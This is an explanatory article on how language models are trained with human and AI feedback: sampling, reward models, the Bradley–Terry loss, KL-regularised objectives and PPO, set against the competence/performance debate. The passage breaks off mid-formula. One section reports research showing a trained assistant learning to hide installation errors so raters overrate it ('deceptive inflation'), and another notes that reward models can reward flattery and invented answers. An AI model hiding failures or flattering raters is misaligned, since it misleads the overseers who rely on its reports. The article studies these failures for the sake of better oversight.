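# How language models are trained on human feedback and on their own evaluations, and what the training shows about their competence

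## What is being trained, and what "competence" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used it to turn a network that predicts text into ChatGPT, released in 2022, and most chatbots since then have been trained with some version of it. Models now do much of the judging, and in some research the model in training judges its own answers. The resulting chatbots are fluent and often correct, but people disagree about what a good answer shows. It might reflect an ability the network had before any feedback, an ability the feedback added, or text the network memorised.

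### Tokens, predictions and samples

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These pieces don't always match units of meaning. In an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 handles 940 as one token but 941 as two ("9" and "41"), which largely explains why such models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers.

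Training starts from a network whose parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, are random. The network takes in a stretch of text, say "The cat is on the", and predicts the next token. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context. It repeats this billions of times. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text.

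The prediction is a whole list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. The network gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

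$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user sees one draw from it. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so a single reply does not show how often it would answer correctly.

### From base model to chatbot

Lambert compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then names the governor of Florida in the same year and mentions John McCain as a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot built on that base model, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and served two terms, with the dates. Both outputs contain the right name. The base model's rambling text could plausibly continue a web page, and next-token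 prediction does not favour stopping once a question has been answered.

In course slides from the University of Washington (2026), a base model asked for 2 + 2 begins with "Four", adds that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then switches to a passage in Chinese about how fast one must move to catch up with light. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* lists four base-model samples for a question about the capital of France: a row of multiple-choice options, more questions about capitals, a full sentence naming Paris, and the single word "Paris". A person picks the full sentence, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. In this example, the chosen answer was already among the samples before anyone gave feedback.

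All training after the base model exists goes by the name of post-training. Its parts, in the order in which developers introduced them to chatbots, are these:

1. People write demonstrations, which are example answers to example prompts, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).
2. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.
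3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to turn those comparisons into a score for any answer.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm samples answers from the chatbot in training (the policy), has the reward model score them, and shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well.
5. With AI feedback, a model does the judging in place of people, usually by applying written principles or a list of criteria.
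6. With self-reward, the policy produces the training signal about its own answers.

AI feedback and self-reward replace parts of the earlier procedure, but a developer who uses them still needs a comparison or a score, and an optimisation step. Reinforcement learning can also do without a learned score where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In his account, the first training on text builds the model's knowledge and broad capabilities, SFT teaches it the question-and-answer format, RLHF reshapes whole answers, and verifiable rewards improve results on questions with checkable answers. This account is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and researchers dispute how far post-training adds abilities and how far it only makes existing ones reliable (elicitation).

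The datasets have grown a great deal. By Lambert's rough figures, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that made the recipe standard, used about 10,000 demonstrations and 100,000 comparisons. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million of each.

As of 2026, the companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Anthropic (2026) describes its newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in nearly identical words, as trained on large and diverse datasets and then given "substantial post-training" meant to produce an assistant that fits the values in the company's written constitution. These descriptions give the aim of the post-training but not the method. Anthropic is a little more specific in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which came out in June 2026. It says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation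 and adversarial testing, so human comparisons are still used. Lambert writes that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI, and he calls 2026 the year of agentic training, in which a model learns to carry out tasks over many steps. Self-reward appears neither in his list of the field's phases nor in Anthropic's short descriptions of the three models.

In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta, estimates that more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, up from "probably" less than a quarter six months before. This is one supplier's estimate of its own business, from the head of its reinforcement-learning products, and it doesn't measure how developers divide their computing budgets. It is consistent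 with Lambert's account of where training is heading.

### Competence and performance

The terms used to describe what this training produces, competence and performance, come from linguistics. Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Recorded speech is full of false starts and mid-sentence changes of plan, which Chomsky attributed to limited memory, distraction and error. He held that the linguist's job is to work out from such data the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Performance would reflect competence directly only for an idealised speaker, free of these problems.

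Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He defines competence more broadly, as the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, and performance as how the system behaves when prompted to express what it knows. His examples come largely from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the infants stared measurably longer at objects that floated without support, apparently surprised. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor skill that the everyday "test" required.

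Working around a limitation can also confirm that a failure reflects a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the only reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired its syntax.

Firestone reports both outcomes for image-recognition networks. Such a network can only choose from a fixed set of labels, which helps explain seemingly bizarre mistakes, such as labeling a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of labels, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. However, nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same or different all stayed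 at or near chance, though they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. Firestone could find no unfair limitation that explained this failure, and he takes it as a sign of a deep difference between the networks and people.

The base model that produced a list of questions about capitals is like the crossword case. An examiner would give that sample zero, but another sample from the same distribution names Paris. The test is poorly matched to what the network does, which is to continue documents.

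The opposite error is to credit a system with an ability because it passed a test. Millière and Buckner discuss a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, with a stored list of sensible replies to anything a questioner might say, all written in advance by a large team. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's, but it would only be looking up replies. Most philosophers deny that such a machine is intelligent. Millière and Buckner compare it with a student who finds the answer key to an exam online and copies it out. Language models could pass tests in a similar way, because their training text may contain the test questions, and because networks of this general type can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random. Millière and Buckner think today's models do more than this,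 since they can blend patterns from their training text into new output, but they recommend treating Blockhead as the default hypothesis and asking for evidence against it. They don't think test scores are enough, and also want evidence about how the network processes information internally.

The human standard of comparison is also a source of error. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" to the habit of scoring machines against an inflated view of human ability. A critic who judges a model incompetent for an occasional mistake in a long calculation should check how well an ordinary person does the same calculation.

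The distinction between competence and performance does not transfer perfectly to language models, and Firestone notes that its exact theoretical status is disputed. Chomsky could call a slip of the tongue a slip because there was good independent reason to think the speaker knew the rule. When a language model fails, it is often unclear whether it lacks the ability or something kept it from showing the ability. Most people would grant a model some ability if half its samples are right, but if only one in a hundred thousand is right, that may be luck. Neither Chomsky's definition nor Firestone's gives a threshold between luck and ability.

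### Three questions about one medical answer

In ordinary talk, "competence" also covers several things that Chomsky's distinction does not separate. For example, someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The chatbot might correctly reply that it generally is not, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that a pharmacist can suggest something else.

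One sense of competence is how often a model gets a task right across many samples and wordings, and training can target that directly. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, used AI feedback to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by experts. During training, another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored the answers against rubrics (checklists of what a good answer contains) that the paper's system had generated. On 500 prompts held back from training, the trained model scored 0.0315 higher on the experts' criteria than a copy trained with a rival set of rubrics (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427), a small gain but clearly above zero. The score measures the content of the answers, but Gemini also graded the final test, so the score depends on what that grader accepts as well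 as on the medicine.

A patient would also want to know whether the model can tell when it is right. Suppose one chatbot answers the warfarin question correctly in 95 samples out of 100 but sounds equally certain in all of them, so the five users who get wrong answers have no warning. A second chatbot is right only 70 times, but it expresses doubt in 28 of its 30 wrong answers and in almost none of its right ones. It is less accurate but far better at telling when it is right, and it might be safer for someone who can check the doubtful answers with a pharmacist. Chomsky made the related point that a speaker's reports about his own competence may be mistaken, so a grammar has to describe what the speaker knows, not what he says he knows.

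The two can also differ in real models. Anthropic tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects, without internet access, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong. If both shares rose on the same questions, the share of declined answers must have fallen. On a score that weighs right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 and worse than the other Claude models in the test. These results don't settle whether the newer model is worse at recognising its own ignorance. Declining to answer is performance rather than competence, and a model could have a usable internal signal of doubt that it was never trained to act on.

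Another question is whether the model understands its answer, or means anything by it. Part of this is referential grounding, the connection between a word such as "warfarin" and the drug it refers to. A medical Blockhead could give the right reply every time, and its builders could store an accurate confidence figure next to each reply, but on the usual view of Block's example it would still understand nothing. A first-week medical student who has never heard of the interaction cannot answer the question, but she knows that she cannot, and when she says "warfarin" she is talking about the drug. Firestone treats this issue as separate from his own, remarking that one can ask whether a machine is "minded" in some deeper sense independently of how similar it is to humans. A fairer test of the chatbot's pharmacology would give a better estimate of how often it is right about warfarin, but it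 need not settle the disagreement over whether the chatbot understands the word.

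## Collecting human judgements and learning a score from them

Training a chatbot to answer the warfarin question well requires a measure of how good an answer is, and nobody can write that measure as a formula. Developers instead rely on a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Two projects, from 2017 and 2020, set this pattern. Their models were tiny by current standards, but their papers describe the human work in unusual detail.

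### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari video games, not text. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Demonstrations don't always help either, because a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body is hard for a person to steer. But a person can often tell which of two attempts looks better.

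People watched pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. One network learned from these choices to predict a reward, and the policy learned to behave in ways that earned a high predicted reward. Both kept learning as new choices came in, so people were always judging fairly recent behaviour.

The best-known result is a simulated robot called Hopper, which learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The judges were among the paper's authors and knew exactly what they wanted to see.

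For the standard tasks, the judges were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the goal. They took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 comparisons each gave mixed results. On Qbert, the system never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than a system trained the same way on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

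The method was cheap because people judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward network scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Choosing prompts and answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR", so the posts served as prompts and the summaries as demonstrations. From about 3 million posts, the researchers kept 123,169. They used only forums that a general reader can follow, and only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would influence the judgements less.

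The team used Reddit posts instead of a more popular dataset of news articles because copying works too well on news. Their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The choice of prompts also limits what the reward model learns about. A narrow set makes it easier to train raters to be consistent, but it is less like what users will ask. The Reddit posts leaned towards relationship advice, and the team worried about how far the results would generalise.

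The team first trained a model to reproduce the Reddit authors' summaries. This kind of training doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, so an invented fact may count for no more than a poorly chosen synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Asking raters to compare summaries lets them decide which errors matter. But the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and the team couldn't afford to test whether spending the same effort on writing excellent demonstrations would have worked as well. The results therefore show that adding comparisons improves on training with ordinary Reddit summaries alone, but not how comparisons would fare against excellent demonstrations.

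The summaries for comparison came from the current policy, the model it started from, the people who wrote the Reddit posts, and some other baselines. Some pairs were much harder to judge than others. Labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labellers comparing two random samples from one policy, to about 85%, for the best labellers comparing easy pairs. Hard pairs might still be more useful for training a reward model. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training several reward networks and asking people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

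### How people judge

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. In a test with simulated raters, comparisons also worked much better on the robotics tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. A comparison doesn't record whether both answers are bad. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons for training, on a 9-point scale that also recorded the labeller's confidence. For part of the final evaluation, labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In these ratings, feedback improved coverage the most.

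For the training comparisons, labellers gave one overall verdict. Their instructions listed six qualities, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with style, and told them to give more weight to those near the top, but set no fixed rule for trading one against another. An overall verdict lets a rater consider something the designer forgot, but it doesn't show how the rater weighed each consideration. Separate ratings for each quality make this visible, but the developer then has to choose the weights. Some developers use separate ratings. For example, one of the reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) learned from absolute ratings on several objectives.

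Labellers also need training. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the team paid labellers by the hour, gave them feedback on a shared set of starting examples, ran a chat room for their questions and fired the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). The margins overlap, so labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

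Taking the most common verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought only one judgement per pair because the same money then covered more pairs. Dropping low-confidence judgements or weaker labellers didn't improve the reward model. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the disagreement probably came from oversights or unclear criteria, although some researchers may have given in to the others.

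Almost anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post, but a crowdworker who has never heard of the warfarin interaction may choose the more reassuring answer. A pharmacist would catch the error but charges more, so the same budget buys fewer comparisons. The raters' backgrounds matter too. Of the 21 labellers who answered the team's survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) argues that a uniform group of raters is a problem for accuracy as well as fairness, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. The argument comes from the philosophy of science, not from a training experiment. It is convincing for contested political or moral questions, but for a drug interaction, one pharmacist's judgement is more useful than the judgements of a large and varied group who don't know the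 answer.

Raters can also give reasons. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed with the post in mind. A bare choice is quicker, but it has only two possible values, so a judge can get it right for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in reward models that write a critique before choosing. The rate of correct choices paired with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model. These figures are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro checked all the critiques, including its own, against human ones. Two small models learned to choose better when the researchers rewarded them for making the same main points as the human critics as well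 as for choosing correctly. Human critiques are expensive, though, and most preference datasets have none.

### Turning choices into a score

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from the model they had already trained on Reddit summaries, replacing the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score $r$. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

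$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. For each comparison, the training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

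Suppose the reward model gives warfarin answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so a choice of A moves the scores slightly further apart, while a choice of B moves them closer together by a larger amount.

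Each adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the option the rater rejected, which is 0.27 when the rater chooses A and 0.73 when the rater chooses B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the adjustments cancel out (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The size of the gap therefore comes to reflect how much raters disagree.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Zero therefore has no natural meaning, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the Reddit authors' summaries. An answer can also score highly without being good, if the answers it was compared with were worse. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means the predicted probability never goes above 95%, however far apart the scores are.

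The formula makes the strong assumption that disagreement is noise around one shared scale. A 73% split could come from a hundred people who each slightly favour A, or from 73 people who need A and 27 who need B, and the scores would be the same. Groups can also have preferences that no scale fits. If one rater ranks three answers ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score.

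Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, object to reducing many people's desires to one function. They trace the problem to the origins of reinforcement learning. Its mathematics came from control engineering, where a goal such as minimum energy use is clear and stable, whereas people's preferences differ and change over time. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a question about drug interactions, where most people want the same thing, than for a request for a poem, where they want very different things.

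### How well the score predicts people

In 2020, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, 43% of the time. Part of this advantage came from length, because training on feedback had made the summaries longer. After correcting for length, labellers still preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the posters' own about 65% of the time. On news articles, which it had never seen in training, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%).

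Reward models still make many wrong predictions. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them, a proprietary one and a public one, on 891 pairs of answers where a person had picked a clear winner:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

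Over all the pairs together, the proprietary model scores about 75% and the public one 62%. The proprietary model belongs to the paper's own team, so an outside test would be useful. Neither model should be expected to reach 100%, because people disagree with each other. If two people agreed on only about three quarters of these pairs, as the labellers did in 2020, then a score of 75% would be about as good as another person's. But the 2020 labellers were different people judging different prompts, and leaving out ties makes the test easier.

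Other benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick out a correct answer. A model could do this well and still be poor at predicting what people like, or the other way round. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has 1,865 cases covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of them contain one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25% on those. Scores can be inflated if test questions leak into the training data. Skywork is a widely used open reward model, and its developers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the original RewardBench.

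Individual taste is even harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell what a particular user would prefer. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any domain. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The 20-billion-parameter version of one reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

### What the score contains

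A reward model's score predicts what the particular raters who supplied its training data would choose, given the instructions and time they had. The score partly reflects real quality. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in good summaries, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it.

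The reward model did worse when the improvement made the summary shorter. People still preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model favoured it only 62.6% of the time, so it was more biased towards length than the raters were. This is probably because longer summaries tend to cover more, and length is much easier for a network to detect than coverage.

Raters' other preferences affect the score in the same way. González Barman and colleagues warn that raters may prefer a simple answer to a scientific question even when it misleads, and may mark down an honest "I don't know", which would favour models that make something up. If raters prefer answers that match their own opinions, agreement will raise the score, and training on that score can produce flattery, or sycophancy. Errors that no rater notices don't affect the score.

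A reward model usually starts as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that it keeps some of that model's leanings, so part of its score doesn't come from the raters. The paper studied open reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. If the paper is right, two developers could train on identical comparisons and get different scores because they started from different language models.

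### L.A. Paul's question about the backflip

The philosopher L.A. Paul raised a different kind of objection at Yale, after a talk by Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*. The forum post *A philosopher’s critique of RLHF* has a transcript. Christian had described the backflip experiment, and Paul pointed out that the people choosing the better clip already knew what a backflip was. She thought the real difficulty was new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, the internet or a president who doesn't follow the rule of law. People are bad at describing such events in advance, and the events can invalidate the judgements a machine learned from. Christian answered that models can have calibrated uncertainty. Paul replied that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something that can't be classified at all.

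Christiano and colleagues present their method as a way to handle tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. This greatly extends what people can teach, since a person who could never steer the simulated robot Hopper through a backflip can spot one immediately. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a backflip with one video and 350 annotations, but someone who knew what a backflip looks like still had to supply the video.

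Raters don't need to have seen the exact case before, though. The reward model for Reddit summaries also worked on summaries of news articles. This is only weak evidence against Paul's claim, because a news summary is a new example of something familiar and a pandemic may not be.

A better reply comes from another of the 2017 tests. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. If people keep making comparisons during training, they can see behaviour like this and mark it down. Paul herself says that people can learn quickly from a single case. If something new turns up during training, and raters can tell which response is better once they see it, they can correct for it in the next batch of comparisons.

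Her objection is much stronger when the new event comes up after the model's release, before anyone has judged a response to it. It is strongest when the raters don't know what a good response would be either. Early in a pandemic, raters comparing two answers about how the disease spreads might all prefer the wrong one, and collecting more of their comparisons would only reinforce the reward model's error.

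One reader of the post suggested training the model to ask questions when it is confused. The post's author replied that it would also have to know when to be confused. Another reader pointed out that people's existing preferences sometimes leave several outcomes acceptable, so choosing one settles a question that was open. A reward model would return a score there too, and the score wouldn't show that the question was open. Most of this also applies to written rules and demonstrations, which come from people who haven't seen the future either. Paul's question therefore shows a limit on human supervision in general. Collecting new comparisons is at least easier than writing a new reward formula.

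### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters know what they want but can't see whether they got it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Chatbots now read web pages and run software that the user never looks at, so the same mistake can happen on a much larger scale.

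Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on such judgements leads to. In their model, the full course of events $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file. From this the rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and compares answers by their expected value under that belief. The reward model then learns

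$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

which is how good the events look to the rater, in place of how good they are.

Their main example is an assistant that has to install software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. In a version with invented numbers, a working installation is worth 2, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −1 and a failure with a hidden error −3. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, so the rater values an empty log at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6.

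| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors gets the best score even though it is the worst option. But if a more suspicious rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above one third, an empty log looks worse than an error message, and leaving errors visible scores higher. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their own version, and in simulations the trained assistant switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

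They call this deceptive inflation. The policy raises its score by making the rater overestimate it more, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that the rater will underestimate it less. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a distrustful rater assumes nothing happened, and the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

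They also prove that when training on partial views goes wrong, at least one of the two problems must be present. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the rater. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates. Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so either $E^+$ has gone up or $E^-$ has gone down. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a policy that fully maximises the learned score and observations that follow from events without any randomness. It shows which way the training pushes, but can't tell us how far a real chatbot has moved.

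A developer who knew what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine which policy was best. In the installation example, for instance, a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs, the developer could learn from comparisons only how much raters value the two cases on average, not how much they value each one.

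The most direct remedy is to let raters see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements made with full information, which are harder to collect, with many that are easier to collect, or letting raters question the system about what it did. Questioning only helps if the answers are true, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Lang and Forré propose modelling the rater's beliefs in terms of broad features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, because people don't have probabilities in mind for every possible sequence of events. The developer could then attribute the rater's approval to the grasp the rater believed had happened. So far this is theory, and it requires a description of the features that raters think in, or at least a model rich enough to cover them.

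## Training the model to score well, and how that goes wrong

A reward model's score only predicts which answers certain raters would choose. The developer fits the reward model to answers much like those the chatbot already gives, so its predictions are more likely to be wrong for unusual answers. Training the chatbot hard to maximize the score pushes it towards such answers. The usual objective therefore also penalizes the chatbot for moving away from the model it started from.

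### The objective and its optimum

Let $\pi$ be the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree completely, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

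This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that everything adds up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

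Substituting $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} = Z\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy appears only in the second part. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Each correct answer's weight is then multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148.4. If the reference model answers correctly 2% of the time, the weights are 0.02 × 148.4 = 2.97 for correct answers and 0.98 for wrong ones, so the best policy is correct about 75% of the time. Raising accuracy further would increase the penalty more than the reward. The objective is 0.275 at 75%, while a policy that was always correct would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.782, for an objective of 0.218.

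An answer with a base probability of one in a million gets the same boost and still only reaches 0.015%. A lower price changes this a lot:

| Base probability of a correct answer | Optimum at β = 0.2 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

So the formula doesn't rule out rare answers. Sampling is the bigger obstacle, because the policy learns only from answers it produces. A developer who draws 64 answers per prompt would see the one-in-a-million answer once in about 15,600 batches. Researchers dispute how far training overcomes this in practice.

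The formula has no term for correctness, either. If a flattering wrong answer scores 1 and the alternatives score 0, its probability also rises from 2% to 75%.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Nobody can list every possible answer and reweight each one, so developers approach the optimum by training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) became the standard method for RLHF. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token.

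"Expected" here comes from another network, the value model, which predicts the eventual score from the answer so far. The difference between what happened and what the value model predicted is called the advantage, $A$. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. PPO then maximises, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

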